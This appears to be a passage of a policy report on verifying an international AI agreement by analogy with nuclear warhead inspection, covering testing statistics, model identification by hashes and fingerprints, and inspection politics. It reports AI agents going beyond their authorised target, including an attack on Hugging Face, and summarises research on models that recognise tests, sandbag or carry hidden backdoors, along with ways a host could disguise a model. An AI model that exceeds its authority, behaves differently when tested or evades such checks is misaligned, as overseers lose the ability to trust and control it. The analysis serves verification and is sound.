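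More data would narrow the intervals but would not settle which row to use. If the inspector wants to know whether Sol can do honest software work, a cheating attempt counts as a failure. But if the inspector is worried about cyberattacks, finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment closely resembles the skill being tested for. The two states would have to agree on which row to use before the test, because afterwards each would know which one suited it.

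The uncertainty is large even without this problem. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The INF inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three, and they had a benchmark for each missile. Parties to a limit on time horizons would have to leave a very wide margin or accept frequent disputes.

### What a run of clean tests is worth

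Some promises concern how often a model does something forbidden. Suppose the inspector asks N for help with banned attacks in 3,000 independent trials, and N never gives any. If N's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

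A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate may not be reassuring, because at that rate a million requests a day would produce a thousand failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The number of trials therefore matters as much as the number of failures. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is clearly an improvement, but a result of 0% from 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and from 1,000 trials with a rate of up to 0.3%.

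The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions, because a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely too. The bound applies only to the kind of input that the inspector sampled, and it holds only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests. The model could behave differently when it detects signs of a test, either on its own or because the host arranged for it to.

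An inspector who samples warheads at random can use the same arithmetic with fewer worries, because a warhead cannot detect that it has been chosen.

### Models that can tell a test from ordinary use

Models can often tell a test from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like roughly 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, which suggests that the tests contained plenty of clues. The models in the study are now old.

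Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. By altering this reasoning, the researchers found that the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test and more when they were unaware of it. Some of the improvement may therefore be confined to tests.

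For N, the more direct concern is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied it as a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones, even using the models' answers, their internals and further training. Some of the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat checks that looked only at their answers.

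People had trained these models to underperform, so the study is not evidence that models do so without such training. That limitation hardly matters for a treaty, because the host controls N's training and has a motive to make N look weak, much as a host with a fake warhead has a motive to make it look real. Unlike a fake warhead, however, the model itself can carry out the deception after the inspector has taken charge of the test.

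### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret signal. Random tests are a poor way to find one. If the signal were a string of 20 random letters, there would be about 20 billion billion billion possibilities, so a billion tests would almost certainly miss it. The 3/n bound would still hold for random inputs, but the host knows the signal and would not choose inputs at random.

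*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject.

The first result applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security already relies on. The dishonest trainer adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. A person who can run the model as often as they like, but not look inside it, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

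The second result holds even if the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers narrower classes of model, chiefly those trained by a method called random Fourier features. An honest trainer using this method draws some of the model's numbers at random. A dishonest trainer plants a backdoor by drawing them from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling the two models apart would require solving a problem about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, that cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish the model with the backdoor from an honest one.

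The theorem does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model trained in the usual way. The second construction depends on details of a much simpler training method, and the first might be visible to an inspector who can read the code and the weights. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) came somewhat closer in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built cryptographic checks into the kind of network that language models use, so that an inspector with the weights could not trigger the hidden behaviour. This is weaker than being undetectable, because an inspector might notice something odd in the network.

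These results show that no amount of testing from outside can guarantee that an arbitrary model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. They leave open whether inspectors could catch the backdoors a real host could build. The second construction also suggests a defence. The trainer cheats only in the choice of random numbers, so an inspector who could confirm that those numbers came from a source neither side controlled would prevent the cheating. Checking the model's history in this way works even though examining the finished model does not.

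### Could an inspector get round this?

Inspecting a model's internal activity as well as its answers might help, because that activity could reveal that the model has recognised a test or is holding something back. But the second team in the sandbagging contest had access to internals and still could not reliably identify which models were sandbagging. Fujimoto and Benz's objection also applies, since two rival states need evidence that experts on both sides would accept. For now, a suspicious internal signal would be a good reason to investigate further, but inspectors could conclude little from not finding one.

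Further training is more promising. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the skill without the password. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others. Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of their underperforming models.

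The method sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it could not reliably tell which models had been hiding something. That is a flaw if the inspector wants to catch a liar, but it matters much less if the inspector wants to know what the host could do with N. The host has the weights and can train N further itself, so if one demonstration is enough to turn N into a capable attacker, the host needs only that demonstration to have one.

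The method also requires someone to supply correct demonstrations, which is difficult for attacks that no available expert can carry out. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and a scorer rewards success, avoids the need for demonstrations but requires a reliable scorer and some early successes to reward. A cryptographic backdoor like the one Draguns and colleagues built is designed to resist elicitation altogether. And the inspector would need to train a copy of N, which is about the most intrusive access a host could grant.

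The remaining option is to write the rule about a procedure instead of about what N can do. Baker and colleagues give examples of such rules, including a requirement that developers put future models through specified tests before large-scale deployment. An inspector would then have to verify that N scored below an agreed level in a named harness with a fixed budget. The inspector could do this by rerunning the test, and the host might be able to prove the result without revealing N. But as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, confirming that a model meets a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger, so someone still has to judge whether the test is a good one.

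The INF Treaty took a similar approach to the range of missiles. For a ballistic missile not listed in the treaty, Article VII defines the range as "the maximum range to which it has been tested". For a cruise missile, it is the distance the missile can fly in its "standard design mode" before its fuel runs out. The negotiators thus defined range by how far a missile had flown in tests, or would fly in a standard configuration, rather than by how far it could possibly fly.

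This substitute made sense for missiles because a missile's engine and fuel physically limit its range, a military would hesitate to rely on a range it had never tested, and flight tests are hard to hide. None of these conditions holds for a model. The host could try N in a better harness inside an ordinary data centre, and nobody outside would notice.

A procedural rule for models would therefore need frequent revision. The INF Treaty had a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, which could agree on new procedures and on how inspectors would use their equipment. A similar body for AI could update the harness, the budget and the amount of further training as elicitation methods improved. It would have to work fast, since changing two settings tripled Sol's scores. The host would also have to retest N under each new procedure, even if N had not changed.

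## How can an inspector tell that a model is the same one as before?

If N passes its test in March, the inspector has to confirm in June that the host is still running N rather than a different model or a further-trained version of N. Almost any rule about AI depends on this step. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because the inspector has to identify which models, data and code the host used before the inspector can test them.

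### Why a template check suits warheads

The natural way to establish a warhead's identity is a template check against a trusted reference, which Kowitt and colleagues call a "golden copy". Inspectors may need to make a surprise visit to a missile base to get one, so the method is practical only if a few references can serve for many warheads over many years.

The American stockpile fits this description well. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains US warheads, lists seven basic designs in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024): the W76, W78, W87 and W88 for ballistic missiles, the W80 for cruise missiles, and the B61 and B83 bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads, an average of more than 500 per design.

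Most of these designs are old. NNSA reports that the average age of the warheads remains high and many weapons have outlived their original design life. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI dates the missile system that carries the W78 to 1979 and the one that carries the W88 to 1990, 47 and 36 years ago. Such dates can understate a warhead's age. SIPRI gives 2006 for the W87, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* says the W87 originally armed the since-retired Peacekeeper missile.

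New warhead designs arrive slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) counts seven warhead modernisation programmes under way at once, but such programmes take years. The W87-1, which will replace the W78, entered development engineering in fiscal year 2023 and should reach the military in the early 2030s. Dismantlement is also slow. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States took about 15 years to dismantle its 400 W84 warheads. An inspector checking them against a template would have needed the template to stay valid for all that time.

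A reference can last that long because a warhead's radiation never stops and changes only in ways that physicists can predict. For example, weapons plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Americium-241 emits its own gamma rays, so an older warhead gives a slightly different reading from a newer one. The inspector can calculate the expected difference, and the host cannot stop the decay.

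Governments have had to decide what counts as the same weapon. The W76-1 and W76-2 belong to the same family, but by SIPRI's figures the first has a yield of 90 kilotons and the second 8. According to the US Department of Defense, the B61 bomb has had 12 variations, which share a basic design but contain different components. NNSA distinguishes modifications, which change what a weapon can do in service, from alterations, which do not. It calls replacing the conventional explosives in a W88 an alteration, and the weapon is still a W88.

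The two states would need a similar distinction for N, but it would be harder to draw. NNSA can predict the effect of a change to a warhead from simulations, experiments and the records of old nuclear tests, but nobody can do the same for a change to a model's weights.

### A hash identifies a file

The simplest signature of a model is a hash of its weights. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the string. As far as cryptographers know, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. A computer that processes two gigabytes per second could hash a 1.05-terabyte model in about nine minutes.

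A hash makes a model easier to identify than a warhead, because no warhead measurement is as exact. Two genuine warheads of one type give slightly different readings, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a well-made fake can exploit. A hash comparison allows none. A hash also protects the host's secrets much better. The reference reading in a template check is usually sensitive, so it has to stay behind an information barrier or in some disguised form. The host could publish the hash of N, because nobody can work back from it to the weights.

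However, a hash does not measure how much a model has changed. A rounded copy of N has a hash as different from the original's as an entirely new model's would be. Accidents can also cause mismatches. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a failed comparison does not show whether the cause was cheating or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The draft proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

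Hashing the file in pieces would help with accidental changes to it. A model of this size has about a million one-megabyte pieces, each with its own hash. A flipped bit changes only one piece, which the host can restore from a backup, while further training of the whole model usually changes nearly every piece. The inspector should still insist on the repair, because a host could deliberately make an edit that affected only a few pieces.

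A more serious problem is that the hash identifies a stored file, which may not be the model answering requests. The host could keep a copy of N on one server for the inspector and run something else on all the others. The inspector needs further evidence that the running model is N, for instance from recomputing a sample of its logged answers with N.

A model running from the right file can still behave differently. Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the originals as the model runs. For a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix of weights, an adapter might consist of two thin matrices with 160,000 numbers each, together about 0.3% of the size of the original. The adapter sits in a separate file, so the hash of the original weights stays the same.

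### What an inspector could measure from outside

Inspectors can detect a warhead's radiation through its casing, but a stored file of model weights emits nothing. A drive holding the weights uses no more electricity than the same drive storing films.

Nuclear programmes also leave traces that can be detected from a distance. Uranium enrichment, for example, releases particles, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent in AI. Nuclear tests are even easier to detect. An international network of 300 stations picks up the acoustic waves and airborne particles they produce, and analysts work out where these came from. A network like this could not detect that a host had added an adapter to N.

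A running model has physical effects, because its chips draw power and exchange data. In training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and sharing results, so their power draw and traffic tend to rise and fall together. When a model serves users, the load follows demand, and most of the data leaving the building may be text. An inspector with power meters and network sensors might therefore be able to tell training from ordinary use.

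Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre has done in total, and checking whether the declared work adds up to that amount. This could expose a large undeclared job. The inspector would also have to predict how much power the declared work should have drawn, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

But an inspector cannot distinguish N from a retrained N, such as one with extra training in cyberattacks, by measuring power and traffic. The two have the same size and structure, so they perform the same number of operations for each token and send messages of the same length. Only the values of their weights differ. A power meter might at best reveal that a model was much bigger than the host had declared, similar to how inspectors under the INF Treaty could use neutron counts to tell three warheads from one.

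For a similar reason, the *System overview* draft rejects such totals as evidence. Knowing how much computing went into training a model, or what share of a data centre's work was training, tells an inspector little about whether the host is running an approved model for a permitted purpose. The draft instead proposes capturing evidence that would identify each piece of work, above all the tokens going in and out.

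### Fingerprints that tolerate some change

Even the slightest change to a model produces a different hash, but a power meter detects almost none of these changes. Statistical fingerprints fall between the two in sensitivity because they measure how similar two models are. A company could use them to recognise a stolen copy of its model even after the thief has altered it.

Under the agreement on M and N, fingerprints could help the inspector confirm that the host is running N and enforce the retirement of M. These tasks call for opposite qualities, because the first needs a check that every other model fails, including close relatives of N, while the second needs one that still identifies M after the host has tried to disguise it.

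A simple fingerprint of the weights works as follows. The inspector, or a device that the inspector trusts, takes the same matrix from the reference model and from the suspect one and writes each out as a long list of numbers, a and b. It then computes their cosine similarity:

Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two models trained from different random starting points should have largely unrelated weights. For unrelated lists of n numbers that average zero, chance alone produces a similarity of about 1/√n in size, or 0.0001 for a matrix with 100 million entries. Even a similarity of 0.01 would therefore be a strong sign of common ancestry.

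This fingerprint should survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, as long as the weights change only slightly. If the change is in an unrelated direction and its size is a fraction e of the original, the similarity becomes 1/√(1 + e²), which is 0.999 for a change of 5%. Quantisation, or storing the weights at lower precision, has a similar effect. Rounding errors a tenth as large as the weights would leave a similarity of 0.995.

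Comparing weights doesn't work against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. The new model can start from its own random weights and have matrices of a different shape, which leaves no corresponding weights to compare. If the host distilled M into a new model P, P could inherit some of M's skill at cyberattacks without its weights resembling M's.

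The host could also hide M without altering its behaviour. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units called neurons, and their order is arbitrary. If the host shuffles them and moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections along with it, the model calculates exactly what it did before, but the similarity falls almost to zero. The inspector can counter this by multiplying the matrix of outgoing connections by the matrix of incoming ones and comparing the products. Each entry in the product is a sum over all the neurons, so shuffling them doesn't change it. Other disguises would need other countermeasures, and the host could test its disguises against every published fingerprint before the inspection.

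An inspector can fingerprint a model from its outputs, without access to the weights. In March, the inspector chooses prompts to which N gives varied answers and collects, say, 500 replies to each. In June, the inspector sends the same prompts to the deployed model and measures how far the new replies differ from the old ones, perhaps by comparing how often each word begins a reply. Chance alone will produce some difference. To estimate how much, the inspector pools the two sets of replies, splits them at random into two halves, measures the difference between the halves, and repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than one split in a thousand gives a difference as large as the one between the March and June replies, something has probably changed.

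Small changes take many replies to detect. Suppose N begins its reply to some prompt with "yes" 60% of the time, and an altered version does so 50% of the time. The inspector would need about 440 replies from each version to make that gap three times its standard error. Using many prompts helps, because small differences across them add up.

How well the method works depends on what the host has done. Fine-tuning may change the answers mainly on the subjects it covered, so prompts about other subjects could miss it. Detecting light rounding might take a great many replies. With distillation, P's developer trained it to answer like M, so comparing outputs could connect the two models where comparing weights could not. But similar answers would be weak evidence of where P came from, since many models are trained on similar text and some on each other's outputs.

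I would not expect either fingerprint to confirm that a dishonest host is running N.

A version with extra training in cyberattacks could score 0.999 on a comparison of weights, and replies on unrelated topics such as cookery would not expose it, however many the inspector collected. A host that recognised the inspector's prompts could also route them to the real N and send everybody else's to another model. For this task the inspector needs a hash, which changes if any weight changes. Fingerprints are better suited to searching, such as finding which of a hundred undeclared files might be copies of M.

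The *System overview* draft suggests a signature that would be harder to imitate. To choose each token, a model's layers produce long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The host would record a compressed version of them, for instance at the last token of a reply. If the host ran the approved N, then running N again on the same text should produce nearly the same activations. Two slightly different models may well choose the same words, but their activations are less likely to match. While the model is running, the inspector could also supply a random value that determines how the host compresses the activations, which would make a record harder to prepare in advance. Somebody would have to run N again on trusted equipment, and the comparison would have to tolerate small rounding differences between chips.

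### How quickly models are replaced

A warhead design can stay in service for more than 40 years, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. The developer may also update a model without announcing a new one, or never release a model publicly, so an inspector could not rely on public releases to know when to test again.

Rapid replacement doesn't make identification much harder, because hashing a new model takes minutes. Testing is slower. If the host had a new model ready every four months and a thorough test took two months, each model would be halfway to being replaced by the time it passed. The host would be impatient to deploy a successor and would have a strong reason to describe it as a minor update to N.

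### Which changes to N should void its approval?

A reasonable principle is that an approval lapses when a change could give N abilities that the test did not cover. The hash of the original weights is a poor guide to such changes, because some harmless changes alter it and some dangerous ones do not. The treatments below are one way to apply the principle.

| Change | Hash of the original weights | Possible treatment |
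|---|---|---|
| Moving N to another data centre | Same | Declare the move |
| Fixing a fault in the software that runs N | Same | Declare the fix and recheck a sample of answers |
| Rounding the weights | Different | Repeat the conversion and run a short test |
| Fine-tuning | Different | Full retest |
| Adding an adapter | Same | Full retest |
| Giving N new tools, memory or a larger computing budget | Same | Retest the abilities these could improve |
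| Removing a filter that blocks dangerous requests | Same | Retest, unless N passed without the filter |
| Distilling N into another model | Same for N | Treat the other model as new |

Rounding is the easiest case to verify. If the host declares the conversion program and its settings, a trusted device can apply them to the approved weights and check that the result's hash matches that of the file in use. A match shows that the rounded model came from N. The short test is still worthwhile, because a dishonest host might have trained N so that some skill appeared only after rounding.

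Even a small amount of fine-tuning calls for a full retest. In the sandbagging experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct demonstration was enough to restore a model's hidden abilities. A limit on the amount of extra training would therefore give the inspector little assurance.

Changes to the harness are harder to classify because they leave the weights unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model. A model might be fairly harmless while it can only write text, but much less so once it can run programs, observe what went wrong and try again a thousand times.

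The host doesn't control every harness. If customers can reach N over the internet, they can write their own instructions, connect it to their own tools and run many copies together. Approving the host's harness would not cover these uses, so the test has to allow for what a capable outsider could build.

Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose the host fine-tunes N a hundred times, each time moving the weights in the same new direction by 1% of their original size. Each version has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 with the one before it, but the last has a similarity of only 0.71 with the N that passed. The inspector should therefore compare each version with the last one that took the full test.

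### Registering the system and testing it again

The *System overview* draft proposes that developers report AI systems during and after training. They would give at least one independent body a hash of every checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training), of the harness, and of anything else they use to run the model or draw out its abilities. A developer could not deploy a system, even internally, until it was on an approved list. Getting onto the list could require passing a standard set of tests.

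The host could list N's weights, adapters, standing instructions, tools, filters and software, with a hash for each, and then hash the list. A change to any component would change the overall hash, and comparing the lists would show which component had changed without revealing its contents. The web pages N reads and the files users upload change too often to register this way, so the agreement could instead limit what N may do. For instance, it could allow N to read web pages but not to run programs on other people's computers.

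The host would also declare each change and classify it as minor or major. The host is likely to mislabel some changes, by accident or on purpose, so the inspector would re-examine a random sample of those declared minor. If the host declares 100 minor changes and one is actually major, checking ten gives a 10% chance of finding it. If five are major, the chance of finding at least one is about 42%. A 10% chance of catching a single serious violation is low, so changes to weights and tools should probably never count as minor.

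Other retests would depend on events outside the host's control. The two states could require one when somebody publishes a better elicitation method, when N does something that its test results had seemed to rule out, or when a fixed period has passed. American warheads undergo a comparable review. Every year, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories assess the warheads they are responsible for, and NNSA investigates any anomalies. NNSA describes this as an assessment of each weapon's existing certification, not a new certification. Warheads need the review partly because their materials age. N's weights do not age, but N would still need retests because people keep finding ways to do more with the same weights.

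The *System overview* draft adds a way to correct mistakes later. The host keeps the recorded traffic, and the inspector holds only the hashes. Months afterwards, the inspector can demand to have particular records examined in a secure environment at the host's site, using software that did not exist when the records were made. A host that wanted to cheat would have to anticipate what this software could detect. It could not get away with discarding an incriminating record, because failing to produce a record that matches its hash would count as failing the check.

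Storage need not be a great obstacle. The traffic in Rinberg and colleagues' example is a terabyte a day, so a year of records would fit on fewer than 200 two-terabyte drives. But the records would be full of customers' private conversations, so keeping them for years would create a security risk.

The host could keep the approved weights as well. In September, the inspector could then have the exact N that passed in March retested in a better harness, whereas a dismantled warhead can't be measured again. If N failed this time, the host could withdraw it, but it would have been in service for six months, and the host might already have trained other models on its answers.

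## Whose secrets are at stake, and who has to let the inspector in?

Testing N, hashing its weights and retesting it months later all require the host to let an inspector in. For a warhead, the government that signs the treaty makes that decision alone, because it also owns the warhead, guards its design and controls the base.

N would probably belong to a company. The company's government could sign the agreement, but the company would hold the weights and logs and employ the people who understand them. Under the US–China agreement that Daley uses as a test case, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. Each has its own secrets and reasons to cooperate or resist.

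According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), states fear that other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their lead. An inspection of N could justify both fears, because the same data centre may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

Warhead designs last for decades, so a leak does long-term damage. N's weights, by contrast, lose much of their commercial value once a better model is on sale, although N's successors may still use its training methods. Some of the secrets in a company's logs also belong to its customers, who never agreed to an inspection.

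### What inspectors see besides the answer

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why hosts so often refuse inspection. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to arm, and thorough enough inspections would expose any cheating. But inspectors also see things they did not come to check. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

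Their model makes the first requirement precise. Suppose a secret effort to arm has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period, after which everybody knows about it. If it doesn't succeed, the inspector detects it with probability τ. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the host complies if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × L ≥ λG − k

Here L is the benefit the host forfeits if the agreement collapses, G is its gain from a successful effort, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 10%, L is 1, k is 0.1 and G is 5 (all invented values), the inspector needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort. If G is 10 instead, the chance has to be at least about 89%. A state that expected a lead in AI to be permanent would have a very large G, so the inspector would need to watch it very closely.

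The second requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. If that limit is below the access needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible. The model implies that the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether each state was complying.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so an inspector who learned how the office worked would also have learned how to get past his guards. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency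 and security. That may be too strong, since the war had several causes, but the case does show that a host with no hidden weapons can have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

Private ownership could make inspection safer. Coe and Vaynman expect less military risk at sites owned by civilian firms that play no part in the state's security, because those sites hold few other secrets. A company that sold N only to the public would fit this description, but not one that also ran N for its country's armed forces.

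Their model also omits the harm a company can suffer when its secrets leak to a competitor, including one in the same country. It counts only the harm that a leak does to the host state in a conflict with its rival. A government might therefore accept an inspection that the company would fight.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

This trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a closer look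 reveals more unrelated information when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the two variables to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five spent at least part of their history in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use and integration is high: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement reached on a technology in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

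A technology can move into or out of this zone. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles shared boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Once the Soviet Union put the missiles in silos, American analysts could tell them apart from space rockets, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Satellites moved into the zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

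Neither warheads nor AI is among the 24 technologies. The place of warheads in the table is therefore an inference from the criteria of Vaynman and Volpe, who discuss AI only as a forecast.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (inferred) | Easy, since they have no civilian use | Low | No treaty has required authentication |
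| Production of plutonium and enriched uranium | Hard | Low | Inspections of civil plants |
| Chemical weapons | Hard | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Inspections with limits to protect trade secrets |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard | High | A ban without inspections |
| AI (forecast) | Hard | High | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls to fail |

Warheads score best on both variables, yet inspectors have never authenticated one under a treaty. Integration measures what an inspection would reveal about other weapons and industries, but a warhead's most dangerous secret is the object itself. N has both problems, because its weights are a secret worth stealing and an inspector who followed N everywhere the host used it could learn about much of the host's economy and armed forces.

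Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI is less discouraging for the agreement on M and N because it concerns limits on military AI, where an inspector would have to work out what a system is for. To check whether the host is running N, the inspector only has to compare the running model with an approved one, and doesn't need to know whether N is being used for civilian or military purposes. If the agreement forbids particular uses of N, however, the inspector would again have to find out what it is being used for.

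### Companies have hosted inspectors before

Civil nuclear plants are the longest-running example. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states without nuclear weapons produce plutonium and enriched uranium if the IAEA can verify that the purpose is peaceful. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how a plant counts and measures all its nuclear material and reports the type, quantity, form and location of each item. The IAEA compares these reports with its own inspection results and with other information, such as trade data and news reports. It keeps states' declarations confidential.

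This arrangement worried industry, and in 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe report that the officials also saw a benefit, because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. Inspections were also easier to accept because nuclear technology was fairly isolated, so a visit to a reactor revealed little about the rest of the country's forces. Inspectors could do much of their work by accounting for nuclear material, without judging how well a plant was designed.

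Krawec considers a system for AI in which companies would submit confidential inventories of their data-centre hardware. She rates its feasibility as low for now because it would need a central body that could compel companies to report. The IAEA, by contrast, deals with nuclear plants through governments that have already accepted treaty obligations.

Chemical companies had more to lose, because their industry supplies much of the economy and its processes are valuable. They pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty's formal rules are still intrusive. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, one member state can request a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice. The other state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection.

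A procedure called managed access protects the host. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. Managed access serves roughly the same purpose as an information barrier, but relies on negotiation instead of electronics. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has had little testing in the disputes it was designed for.

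The attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Experts began studying methods in 1991, and in 2001 the United States rejected the resulting protocol. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection: concern about companies' proprietary information, and the judgment that the protocol would not have worked. The American ambassador said a country that cheated could still hide significant efforts in facilities it had no duty to declare. Daley adds disputes over biodefence and export controls.

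One reason makes the protocol too intrusive and the other makes it too weak, but the two are compatible in Coe and Vaynman's terms. The inspections that companies would tolerate may have fallen short of those needed to catch a cheat.

An inspection of N could resemble either the chemical or the biological case. Checking whether a file's hash is on an approved list is like testing a sample for a banned chemical, because the result is narrow and reveals little else. Determining whether N is dangerous is closer to working out what a biotechnology laboratory could make, which takes broad access and expert judgement.

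### Does secrecy create a spiral of doubt?

Daley argues that in AI the trade-off between transparency and security is self-reinforcing. Suppose a state lets a rival monitor its data centres. Even harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable the country's chips are, so the state restricts the data. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying.

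Better analysis software helps the inspector detect cheating, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. The host has to consider what a rival might one day infer from records it stores now.

Each step is plausible, but the history of the INF Treaty suggests that the spiral can stop. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories, and decided they could not accept their own proposal.

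From 1986, they looked for a narrower arrangement, which Coe and Vaynman describe as access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Restricting access made the agreement easier to reach, though everybody understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The United States judged the plan good enough, and Soviet leaders decided that their military's secrecy was mostly covering up incompetence.

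Daley's opening example doesn't quite follow the spiral either. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree, and with doubts about compliance unresolved, they settled on a narrower treaty that left out underground tests.

Iraq fits the spiral much better. The United States kept demanding more access, Iraq kept resisting, and each refusal looked like further evidence of guilt. Nobody was inspecting the United States in return, so it could ask for more without exposing its own secrets. But under a reciprocal agreement, any demand for access applies to both sides, which discourages excessive ones. Reciprocity would restrain the United States and China too, though less if one of them had far fewer secrets to lose. The short life of commercial secrets should also help, because a three-year-old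 record of a training run may reveal methods that competitors have already surpassed.

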